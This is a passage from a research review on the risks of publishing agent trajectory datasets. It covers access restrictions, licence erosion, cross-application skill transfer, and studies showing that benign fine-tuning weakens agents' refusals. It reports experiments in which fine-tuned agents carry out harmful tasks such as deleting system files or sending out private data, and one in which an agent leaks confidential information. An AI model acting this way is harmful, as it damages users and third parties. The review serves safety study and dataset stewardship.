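Tang and colleagues combine tiered access with excluding sensitive data. Their software filtered out sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones, during recording. A model then flagged private details in the screenshots, participants decided which images to keep, and fixed rules caught some of what remained. The team permanently deleted high-risk images, so even approved researchers can't obtain them.

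The team had a good reason to share real recordings under restrictions instead of publishing only invented ones. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to predict when a user needs help. Training on 741 real examples raised accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of AI-generated examples raised it only to 62.1%. Restricting access to the real data can preserve this advantage, which would be lost if the data were left out.

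Both plans have gaps. Tang and colleagues don't name the people who approve applications or the criteria they apply. They promise to delete a participant's data within seven days if the participant withdraws, but they don't say whether approved researchers must delete their copies too.

Chen and colleagues handle that problem better, at least for voices. Their consent form describes a separate collection of audio recordings, which other researchers may receive only if they agree not to share any part of it and to delete recordings when the team asks. The rules for screen recordings are less clear. The consent form allows the team to put them in a public dataset, and one appendix promises to make them publicly available, but another restricts them to research use. Both can be true if anyone can download the files under research-only terms, but then nobody checks what users intend to do with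 the files before they download them.

Nearly all the named exclusions protect the people in the recordings. Neither list mentions spam, fraud or automated account creation. The broader limits would still rule out most such projects, because they are rarely done for research. But a curator concerned about misuse would do better to name these uses, because a specific ban gives a hosting platform a clearer reason to act on a complaint.

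### Public copies of WildGUI and AGUVIS

*Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildGUI, a dataset created from YouTube tutorials and far broader than GUI-360°. It contains 12.7 million trajectories and 124.5 million screenshots from more than 1,500 applications and websites. The team started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million videos and narrowed them to about 20 million that seemed to be about using software. A model then scored these videos for relevance, clarity of instruction and recording quality, and the team kept 4.16 million. The model did not score them for possible misuse.

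get2rot's *WildGUI* is a public duplicate on Hugging Face, made by another user. It contains a screenshots folder and 19 annotation files, which come to nearly 78 gigabytes. The page carries the notice "Duplicated from xwm/WildGUI", a copy of the original description and the CC BY-NC 4.0 tag. The licence allows such copying, so the duplicate is an example of it working as intended.

The duplicate also weakens the original team's control. It is a separate repository, so it would remain if the original were deleted. If Xiong and colleagues discovered that some videos taught people to take over accounts, they could remove those trajectories from their own files, but they would have to ask get2rot to do the same. They couldn't use the licence to insist on it, because a creator can't revoke a Creative Commons licence for people who already have the work and follow the terms.

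A third repository, joker-112's *WildGUI Screenshots*, holds the images for the last four of the 19 parts. The main repository holds the images for the first 15 and the annotations for all 19. The *WildGUI Screenshots* page describes the images as intended for research on agents and recorded 4,052 downloads in a month. Withdrawing WildGUI completely would require coordinating at least three accounts and reaching everyone who had already downloaded the files.

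The AGUVIS data, which another team introduced in 2024 for training agents that work from screenshots, also has a mirror. alucent's *AGUVIS Collection* offers the part meant for training on computer and phone trajectories, and had 125 downloads in a month. The page credits the original paper and has a licence field, but its description lists no permitted or prohibited uses. Nothing on the page suggests that the copying broke a rule.

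The mirror has a click-through gate, and so does alucent's *mirror Jedi*, a copy of another dataset for interface agents. But Hugging Face shares users' contact details with whoever runs the gated repository, so the mirror's owner can build a list of users that the original team never sees. If the original team found a problem in the data, it would have to warn those users through alucent.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

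The best-known evidence on takedowns comes from computer vision. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). In 2019, after criticism over privacy and surveillance, Microsoft had withdrawn one of the three datasets they studied, MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of well-known people), and researchers at Duke University had withdrawn another, DukeMTMC (video of pedestrians on campus). Researchers kept using the data from both, partly through copies and new datasets built from it.

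The same could happen with agent data, since developers often combine several datasets into one training collection. A withdrawn trajectory might remain in such a collection under a different name. Deleting the trajectory also wouldn't undo its effect on models already trained on it.

A takedown is still worth attempting because it stops casual users from finding the data and signals to universities and companies that they should stop using it. It is more effective early, when fewer people have made copies. A curator who is unsure about an application has reason to start with a small release, since adding trajectories later is easy and recalling them is nearly impossible.

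### How licence terms disappear

Copies like get2rot's keep the original terms, but developers often drop those terms when they turn data into models and models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often this happens. They collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for applications that use any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude code that only mentions a model in a comment, they analysed each file's structure and looked for commands that load or run the model. This left 136,375 code repositories.

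They then compared the licences at each end of a link, such as a dataset and a model trained on it. A link counted as a violation if the two licences were incompatible, as when someone trains a model on data licensed only for non-commercial use and releases it under MIT. Compatibility partly depends on interpretation, so they also tried two existing sets of rules, from the European Commission's licensing tool and an earlier study of models on GitHub.

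| Link | Links compared | Violations under the team's rules | Under the EU tool's rules | Under the earlier study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. About 85% of those violations involve permissively licensed applications that use models under special machine-learning licences, many of which ban certain uses. The EU tool's rules don't cover the special terms in these licences. The team's rules do, but they may overcount violations. An application that only loads a model by name might not redistribute it, so a duty to pass on the model's terms might not apply.

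The figures on how often licence labels carry over don't depend on the compatibility rules. Only 20.7% of the links from non-commercial datasets led to a model with a non-commercial licence. From model to application, the share that kept the same type of licence was 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 0.4% for machine-learning licences. A developer who looks only at the application's licence will therefore probably never learn that the restriction existed, though a changed label doesn't prove that anyone used the data commercially or for a banned purpose.

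The 2026 follow-up by Jewitt and colleagues examined the obligations in permissive licences, which are the simplest to meet. Of 1,015 datasets with a permissive label, only 36 included the full licence text, and only 23 also had a copyright notice. Just 16 of the 58 models linked to datasets with both kept the notice. Among 2,104 links from models with both to applications, the notice was kept in 121. The sample of 58 models is small, but if developers lose a notice that they could keep by copying a text file, they are unlikely to take more care with a paragraph on prohibited uses.

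Licence terms can also be lost before anyone trains a model. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the origins and licences of 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used collections. According to Jewitt and colleagues' summary, many datasets had no explicit licence documentation, and hosting platforms sometimes listed a dataset under more permissive terms than its creators intended.

None of these audits reports separate results for agent trajectories. The rates could be better for agent data, which is newer and has fewer users, but curators have no particular reason to expect that. Clear labelling is an easy precaution. A curator can put the licence in its own file, repeat the prohibited uses at the top of the dataset card and include a short notice in every data file, so that people who copy only part of the dataset still receive the terms.

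### Who can act on a breach

Enforcement requires someone to notice a breach, and curators have few means of doing so. Download counts don't identify users or their purposes. Model descriptions could help, but only 7.1% of the 1.9 million Hugging Face models that Jewitt and colleagues checked in August 2025 listed any training data in their metadata. A fraudster who fine-tunes a model in private won't publish a description.

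If a curator discovers a breach, the options depend on the tool used to restrict the data. The copyright holder, who may be the curator or an employer, can sue over a broken licence. Jewitt and colleagues cite two such cases involving software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating an open-source licence.

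Claims over training data are less certain. A licence matters only if the user needed permission, and US courts have disagreed on whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, which requires no permission. One court rejected that defence for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material. Another accepted it, in part, for Meta's training on books. Whether a trained model counts as a copy of its data is also unsettled, and this affects whether the data's licence applies to the model.

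A licence on trajectories could be weaker than the same licence on a program. US copyright protects only what humans create, and AI agents produced many of the published trajectories, including those in GUI-360°. A team may have rights in the selection and arrangement of such a dataset but few in the individual clicks, and the screenshots show software that belongs to someone else.

A signed data use agreement avoids some of this uncertainty because the curator can sue for breach of contract. But it binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't cover a stranger who finds a leaked copy. Online terms of use fall somewhere in between. According to Jewitt and colleagues, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many AI restrictions in such terms are fragile compared with conditions in the licence.

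Hosting platforms can often act faster than a court. Hugging Face can remove a repository or close an account without deciding whether a model is a copy of its training data, but it can't delete files on a private computer. Participants in a recording may also have rights under privacy law or the consent form they signed. Victims of a fraudulent agent would generally have no claim under the dataset's licence, which is an arrangement between the curator and the user, so they would have to pursue the fraud itself.

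The court cases that Jewitt and colleagues discuss concern software, legal texts, books and images, not agent trajectories, so a curator who bans certain uses of trajectories can't point to a precedent in which such a ban was upheld. The ban is most likely to influence companies and universities, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, and is unlikely to deter someone who already plans to steal.

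## How far skills learned in released applications carry over to excluded ones

Context restriction protects against misuse only if an agent trained on the released applications gains little skill in the excluded ones. It doesn't depend on users obeying a licence.

Mu and colleagues didn't test this assumption for GUI-360°, and there is little evidence from other work. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning mostly evaluate them on tasks and interfaces similar to those used in training. In two experiments from 2026 that held out whole applications, training only on other applications produced very roughly a fifth to a half of the improvement gained by also training on the held-out ones.

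### Measuring transfer

Transfer is improvement in applications that were absent from the training data. To express it as a share, a researcher needs three scores for the same model on the same test, which covers only the excluded applications:

- B, the score before training
- R, the score after training on the released applications alone
- T, the score after training that also includes the excluded applications

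The transfer ratio is the gain without target-application data divided by the gain with it:

transfer ratio = (R − B) / (T − B)

Suppose a model completes 20% of email tasks before training, 25% after training on office software, and 40% after training on both office software and email. Training on office software alone produced 5 of the 20 percentage points gained by training on both, a ratio of 25%, so leaving out the email data removed three quarters of the benefit. A ratio of 100% would mean that leaving it out removed none of the benefit, and a negative ratio would mean that training on office software alone made the model worse at email.

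The ratio doesn't measure how capable the agent is. A model that could already do 80% of the email tasks before training would be useful to a spammer whatever its ratio. The ratio is also unreliable when T is close to B, because a difference of one or two tasks can change it greatly.

### The CUA-Universe experiment

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores in *CUA-Universe*. They prepared sixteen desktop applications so that an agent can operate each one both through the screen and with commands written for that program. Eight come from the OSWorld benchmark and include a web browser, an email program and three office programs. The other eight are Audacity, Blender, Draw.io, Godot, Kdenlive, OBS Studio, QGIS and Zotero, whose uses include editing audio, building 3D models, making maps and managing references.

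Shi and colleagues had a large model, Kimi K2.5, attempt automatically generated tasks in all sixteen applications. They kept the 4,923 attempts that a second model judged successful and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They trained one version only on attempts from the eight applications outside OSWorld, and another on attempts from all sixteen. They tested both versions and the original model on 244 OSWorld tasks, with screen and commands available. The last column of the table is calculated from the models' scores.

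| Test application | Before training | Trained on eight other applications | Trained on all sixteen | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 23.9% | 26.1% | 37.0% | 17% |
| GIMP (images) | 26.9% | 30.8% | 42.3% | 25% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 8.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% | 20% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 27.7% | 25.8% | 31.8% | −46% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 34.8% | 39.1% | 52.2% | 25% |
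| Thunderbird (email) | 33.3% | 46.7% | 73.3% | 33% |
| VLC (media player) | 29.4% | 31.4% | 37.4% | 25% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 26.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% | 50% |
| All 244 tasks | 24.2% | 27.4% | 40.2% | 20% |

Training on the eight other applications raised the overall score by 3.2 points, which is 20% of the 16.0-point gain from training on all sixteen. The paper's text gives the larger gain as 13.2 points, which would raise that share to 24%. The 13.2 figure doesn't match the totals in the paper's table, but it does match the rows for individual applications, which average about 37.4% when weighted by number of tasks.

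Thunderbird is the most important case because a cautious curator would be likely to leave out email. Without any email training, the model improved by 13.4 points in Thunderbird, a third of what it gained when the training included Thunderbird. But the test has only 15 email tasks, so this is an improvement of two tasks. The negative figure for Impress reflects a loss of about one task out of 47. The differences between applications are therefore a poor guide to which ones a restriction protects best.

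### Why the 20% is a rough estimate

Even the overall figure depends on few tasks, since a gain of 3.2 points on 244 tasks is about eight tasks. If the scores came from independent samples, the margin of error on that gain would be about 8 points either way, and the true ratio could be anything from zero to well over half. The real margin is probably narrower because all versions of the model attempted the same tasks.

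The amount of data also differs. The eight applications from outside OSWorld supplied 2,526 trajectories with 140,088 steps, while the full set has 4,923 trajectories with 235,408 steps. Some of the 16.0 points may come from having 68% more steps, regardless of which applications they show. The 20% figure would then be too low, because extra data from any application might have produced part of the gain attributed to the target applications. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of steps fixed and replace some of the trajectories from other applications with trajectories from the target ones. It would also need several models, because Shi and colleagues ran the comparison on only one.

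Most of Qwen3.5-9B's gain seems to come from learning to combine commands with clicking. On a separate benchmark by the same team, the model never used a command before training, and afterward commands made up about a quarter of its actions. When Shi and colleagues gave the fully trained model only the screen on the OSWorld tasks, it scored 23.4%, against 21.7% for the original model. The 20% therefore mainly measures how far that skill carries over to programs whose commands the agent sees listed in its instructions but hasn't practised. It is weak evidence about GUI-360°, which consists mostly of ordinary clicking and typing.

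Finally, every application and task in the experiment is benign. Sending a test email reasonably approximates the mechanical part of sending spam, but a spammer also has to get past filters and account limits. Other kinds of misuse may be easier to learn. Filling in a sign-up form requires little knowledge of a particular program, so that skill might carry over better than those needed for the average OSWorld task. The transfer ratio also doesn't measure whether a fine-tuned agent would agree to a harmful task, which depends on how training affects its refusals.

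### Held-out apps on phones

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Android in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*. Their agent learned by practising in simulated phones rather than from recordings, and a script checked whether it had completed each task. They started from UI-TARS-7B, which had already learned from a large collection of trajectories. They created three splits of the AndroidWorld benchmark, called AndroidWorld-Generalization, which differ in what is new to the agent at test time.

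| New in the test | Practice | Test | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details, such as a file name | 1,149 tasks in 17 apps | 234 tasks in the same apps | 21.8 points |
| Type of task | 836 tasks in 14 apps | 54 tasks in the same apps | 15.7 points |
| App | 905 tasks in 12 apps | 48 tasks in 5 other apps | 8.3 points |

Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another reinforcement learning algorithm. The gain on new details fell to 17.1 points, but the other two gains stayed the same. (Their abstract gives 26.1 points for new details. That run introduced easy tasks first and used a larger test set, so 21.8 is the fairer comparison.)

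The three gains come from different tests, so dividing 8.3 by 21.8 wouldn't give a transfer ratio. Gu and colleagues also let a separate copy of the model practise briefly in each of the five held-out apps, using eight tasks per app that didn't appear in the test. This added another 10.4 points on the same 48 tasks. The agent therefore gained 8.3 points without practice in the target apps and 18.7 points with it, so the first gain was 44% of the second.

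That ratio is probably too high. The agent had 500 rounds of training in the first twelve apps but only 50 in each target app, and longer practice in the target apps would probably have increased the total gain, which is the ratio's denominator. The ratio also depends on the training method. A single model that practised in all five target apps gained only 6.3 points on top of the 8.3 from training on other apps, which would put the ratio at 57%. The test also had only 48 tasks. The success rates correspond to 9 tasks before training, 13 after training on other apps and 18 after practice in the target apps, so one task more or less would change the ratio by several percentage points.

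In one respect the experiment understates what an outsider could achieve, because an agent may need little data from the target app. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, had the agent write and revise notes on useful procedures while it practised. With the same eight practice tasks per app, its score in the five held-out apps rose from 27.1% to 45.0%. The agent learned from its own attempts and a signal indicating which ones had worked, so nobody had to supply a recording of the task.

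Guo and colleagues also trained a model on 12 apps and compared its performance on two groups of held-out apps. Six of the held-out apps shared a Google Play category with a training app, and seven belonged to new categories.

| | Familiar category | New category |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 12 other apps | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| After practice in the target apps, with notes | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Gain from practice | 23.2 points | 4.9 points |

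The first row doesn't prove that skills carry over better within a category. Guo and colleagues give no scores from before training, and the apps in new categories may simply be harder. The agent could also draw on notes from similar apps only in the familiar categories. Still, the pattern suggests that a curator who leaves out one email app but keeps another loses data and gains little protection. Leaving out all email apps would probably protect better.

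How far a skill carries over also depends on which applications are released. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares training environments and finds that transfer to unseen ones depends on how much information the agent has to process and how much planning the tasks require. Neither property has much to do with whether an application is benign. A long spreadsheet task on a crowded screen may teach an agent more transferable skills than a two-step task in a banking app. A curator who screens only for harm could easily release the applications that teach the most transferable skills.

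### The same task in a different app

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested existing agents in apps that do the same job. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 types of task in ten categories, such as notes, calendars and text messages. Each task keeps the same goal, starting conditions and definition of success across apps. For example, the agent has to set an alarm for 6 p.m. in several clock apps. Of the 52 apps, 41 are new and 11 come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark many agent developers use. A person checked that every task is possible in every app it applies to.

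Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of the tasks in the AndroidWorld apps and 27.3% in the new apps. Two other systems, which use a large model to plan and a smaller one to find where to click, also did worse in the new apps.

| Agent | AndroidWorld apps | New apps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% |

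These figures cover only the tasks Tran and colleagues took from AndroidWorld. The average drop was about the same on the tasks they wrote themselves.

The experiment by Tran and colleagues measures robustness at test time, meaning how well a finished agent copes when the interface changes. It doesn't measure the effect of leaving an app out of the training data, so dividing 27.3 by 38.7 doesn't show that 71% of an agent's skill carries over to unfamiliar apps. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without data from the new apps, whereas Tran and colleagues tested agents as their developers had released them. They acknowledge that the training data of these agents is largely unknown. Some agents may have practised in the "new" apps, and some may never have practised in the AndroidWorld ones. The new apps may also be harder to use. Neither the numerator nor the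 denominator of the transfer ratio can be calculated from these results.

UI Voyager-4B completed 53.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks in the original apps but 23.2% of the newly written tasks in those same apps. The 13 systems in the study averaged 46.0% on the old tasks and 45.2% on the new ones, so the new tasks weren't harder in general. This agent seems to have learned particular tasks in particular apps, and a curator could withhold that kind of skill quite effectively.

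Tran and colleagues also gave five of the agents a short plan for each task, which another model had written from the instruction without seeing the app. Success rose by 3.2 points in five of the categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. In the categories where the plans helped, they helped more in the AndroidWorld apps than in the new ones. The agents apparently struggled mainly to find the right controls on an unfamiliar screen, which a general plan can't help with.

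General ability can still make up for unfamiliarity with an application. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the new apps than most other agents did in the original ones. As small open models improve, restricting the dataset may limit them less in the excluded applications, because they will need less training data to work in them.

### Missing facts and missing skills

Some of the best evidence that leaving out data can work comes from pretraining, in which a language model first learns from a huge collection of text, rather than from agent training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about potentially dangerous biology from pretraining data. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier reviewed some of them. The stricter version removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. The researchers then trained models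 with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of biology knowledge related to weapons, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words and parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Over 10,000 training steps, they resisted learning the material better than models with other safeguards did. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

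This doesn't necessarily support context restriction, although both methods keep harmful material out of training. O'Brien and colleagues controlled everything their models learned from, whereas someone who publishes agent trajectories controls only one fine-tuning dataset. Users will add it to a model already trained on text about email programs, screenshots of them and perhaps practice in using them. Withholding trajectories can keep a model from improving, but it can't remove skills the model already has. Qwen3.5-9B completed a third of the Thunderbird tasks before Shi and colleagues trained it.

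The effect of filtering also depends on what the filter removes. Maini et al. and Li et al. filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien et al. suggest that this is because tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from almost any text. By contrast, they suggest, a filter can remove most traces of scientific facts, which are precise and appear in a small share of documents. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it on agents that operate software.

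Operating an application seems to require both precise facts and general skills. An agent that has never used a particular mail program may not know where to find its filters, but clicking, typing and checking the result are general skills. Gu and colleagues describe an agent that failed to delete a particular recipe before training and succeeded afterward, although it had never practised that type of task. It had practised searching for food by name, which also involves finding the right item in a list. Excluding an application from the training data removes the facts about it but leaves many examples of the general skills.

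Even the facts an agent lacks about an excluded application are easier to replace than facts about biology, because much of what it needs is on the screen. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. An unfamiliar email program gives an agent similar help, since its buttons have labels and its menus list what the program can do. This help is incomplete, since the agents that Tran and colleagues tested still did much worse in new apps. But an agent can open a menu to see what it contains, and a user can paste the manual into the agent's instructions.

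The cost of replacing the data also differs. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good training data to be an attacker's main obstacle, and they didn't publish the documents they had removed. They say it cost more than $200,000 to create the biology dataset used in their fine-tuning attacks, along with related datasets and tests. Trajectories for ordinary software are far cheaper. Shi and colleagues needed about 10,000 attempts to build their training set, which took less than two days on one large server. At their average of 26 cents per attempt, using the model would have cost about $2,600.

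This only works where an agent can practise freely and something can score its attempts. Both are easy with a desktop program that anyone can install. On a live bank or social network, thousands of attempts would probably get the accounts blocked, and the operator wouldn't provide a script to check which ones succeeded. An outsider would have to build a replica first, as Awadallah and colleagues did for email and marketplaces. Withheld trajectories are therefore likely to be hardest to replace for online services that require an account.

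## What training on benign tasks does to refusal of harmful ones

Context restriction also depends on harmless data producing a harmless agent. Even if office recordings teach an agent little about email, they could make it more willing to carry out harmful requests in programs it can already use. Most developers start from a model already trained to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that training. Mu and colleagues didn't test whether models still refused anything after training on GUI-360°.

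### Ordinary web and coding tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, 2025) fine-tuned language models on existing datasets of harmless tasks, one for web navigation and one for writing and running code. They tested each model on benign and harmful tasks before and after training.

The benign web tests were 165 tasks from the WebArena-Lite benchmark. For the harmful tests, the team built WebDojo, a set of seven mock websites, and used 63 tasks such as buying illegal goods, posting abuse and uploading illegal files. None needed more than four steps. In the coding tests, the benign tasks were simulated household chores that the agent solved by writing code, and the harmful ones included deleting critical system files and sending private data to a server.

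| Model and training data | Benign tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
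| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every model Hahm and colleagues tested completed more harmful tasks after training on harmless ones. However, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 also refused more harmful web tasks after training than before. These figures don't quite support the researchers' claim that refusals fall as skill rises, which they describe as part of a consistent trade-off between capability and safety.

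An agent can fail to complete a harmful task because it refuses or because it tries and fails. Before training, Qwen2.5 completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks and refused 2, so it presumably attempted most of the other 52 and failed. After training, it completed 36 and refused 8, so the extra completions came from greater skill. The same is true of GLM-4, which went from 17 completions to 34 while its refusals rose from 2 to 3.

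Llama is the clearest case of lost refusals. On the web tasks, it completed 24 more harmful tasks and refused 15 fewer, so lost refusals can account for at most 15 of the 24. In the coding tests, its success on benign tasks didn't change, but its refusals almost disappeared.

The web agents' prompt also includes the instruction "try your best not to reject user's demand". This probably lowered refusals both before and after training, and it may help explain why two of the models refused almost nothing to begin with.

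However, agents often refuse few harmful requests even before they are trained on benign trajectories, so this training explains only part of the weakness. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini refused about 90% or more of the harmful requests in a chatbot test but only 18.2% of those in AgentHarm, a test that gives the model tools to carry out the requests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same pattern.

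### The first words of the response

Hahm and colleagues trace the lost refusals to the opening words of the agent's response. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on WebDojo began with "I cannot", but afterward the model gave high probability to openings that start carrying out the task.

Training on benign tasks makes refusals less likely because the model learns to imitate examples that respond with an action. The probabilities of all possible first words add up to one, so when training makes the start of an action more likely, it makes "I", the usual first word of a refusal, less likely. The training examples contain only harmless requests, but a harmful request comes in the same format, with the same kind of web page and the same list of permitted actions, and the model has learned to follow such a prompt with an action. Once it has begun an action, it tends to continue.

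To test the idea, the team forced Llama's responses to begin with "I can't". Completion of harmful web tasks fell from 76.2% to zero, and refusals rose from zero to 100%. The starting figures differ from those in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 100% refusal rate may be partly automatic, since WebDojo counts a response that begins with "I can't" as a refusal. In the coding test, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6% to 11.1%. The forced opening also cut the agent's success on benign web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%.

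Hahm and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by the internal activity they produce in the model. The fine-tuned agent still reacted strongly to phrases such as "hacking tools", even in tasks it went on to carry out. When the team strengthened this signal at the last position before the response, refusals on WebDojo rose from zero to 95.9%. The agent apparently still recognised harmful requests but had stopped acting on that recognition. The classifier learned from chatbot requests, so it may be less accurate for web tasks.

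The team's remedy, PING, searches for a better opening sentence than "I can't". GPT-4o proposes 100 candidates over 20 rounds, and PING keeps the one that best combines refusing harmful tasks with completing benign ones. On average, PING raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points in web tasks and 44.6 points in coding, and lowered success on benign tasks by 1.8 points in each.

The averages include some weak results. Even with PING, Llama refused only 35.6% of the harmful coding tasks. Gemini refused 69.5%, but its success rate on benign tasks fell from 83.9% to 79.0%.

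PING is also of limited use to a curator. The sentence it adds isn't stored in the model, so whoever runs the agent has to insert it every time, and a spammer would leave it out. PING could help a company that trains an agent in good faith and wants it to refuse customers' harmful requests.

### Deleting the harmful steps

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested whether cutting the bad parts out of a bad trajectory makes it safe. The experiment measured misconduct that nobody had requested, not refusal of harmful requests.

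Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent does something harmful while completing an ordinary task. In one, an agent analysing students' work finds an unrelated program using the processor and lowers its priority. Gemini then made a second dataset by removing the harmful steps and any references to their results. For a third, Gemini wrote trajectories that were benign from the start, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote another version of these. The last dataset was a sample of the same size from ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples.

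Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and ran the resulting models 1,000 times through an Anthropic scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs in which the model leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Benign from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
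| Benign from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| ToolACE | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful trajectories had left traces throughout the recordings, perhaps in the wording of the tool calls or in their order. The experiment doesn't identify the traces. A check of the tool names found nothing suspicious, but traces could remain elsewhere, for example in the arguments to the tool calls or in the gaps where Gemini had cut steps.

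The benign datasets matter more for context restriction, since a curator who follows it would not deliberately record harmful actions. Gemini's benign trajectories raised leaking by 10.9 points over the original model, a little more than half the rise from the filtered trajectories. ToolACE raised it by only 2.7 points, so benign datasets can have quite different effects. The Gemini and Claude datasets used the same tasks and instructions, so the choice of model that generates the trajectories seems to matter too, although the difference between the two is only just statistically clear.

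These results come from one model and one prompt per scenario, and an AI judge scored the outcomes. Unlike most published agent data, the trajectories contain no written reasoning. The effect was also narrow. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every model, and tests for scheming against developers found none. Still, the experiment is a warning for curators who delete harmful steps after collection. Discarding the whole trajectory is safer, but it wouldn't help if trajectories with no harmful step also carry the traces.

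### Harmless data or missing refusals?

Training on benign tasks may weaken refusal because a dataset of only completed tasks has no examples where the agent should stop. If so, adding some examples of refusing to the harmless recordings would prevent the problem.

Results from outside agent training fit this explanation. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school-level maths problems weakened refusals in two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. Maths problems are already innocuous, so choosing an even more innocuous application is unlikely to prevent this. The choice of examples still matters, however. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that benign examples resembling harmful ones did more damage.

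Training on benign data can also make a model less likely to act. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model used a tool on all 400 simple test prompts before it was trained on public tool-use data. After training, it answered 374 of them without one. This is a failure to act rather than a moral refusal, but it suggests that models learn whichever habit the examples favour.

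The most direct test is OS-BLIND, a benchmark from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 300 tasks has an innocent instruction that can still end in harm. For example, the user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential passwords. The open-source agents tested never refused, and most of them caused harm in at least one of three attempts on more than 90% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so on 73.0%. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that small, harmless-looking changes to ordinary instructions led several leading agents to do damage.

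*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares several training mixes on OS-BLIND, with the same number of training steps for each.

| Training mix | OS-BLIND tasks without harm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and examples of handling risks | 13.0% |
| The same, plus 81 trajectories that show a refusal | 66.3% |

Just 81 examples of refusal accounted for most of the improvement. The measure is flawed because an agent that gets stuck also causes no harm, but 81 examples are unlikely to have made the agent much more likely to get stuck. The paper's explanation is that training on ordinary tasks never teaches an agent when to stop, even if the underlying model can refuse. This agrees with what Hahm and colleagues found inside their agents.

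The comparison shows that adding refusals can repair the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the benign data is harmless. Hahm and colleagues' results for Llama show that benign training had damaged the behaviour. The practical advice for a curator is still to include refusals.

### What refusal examples cost

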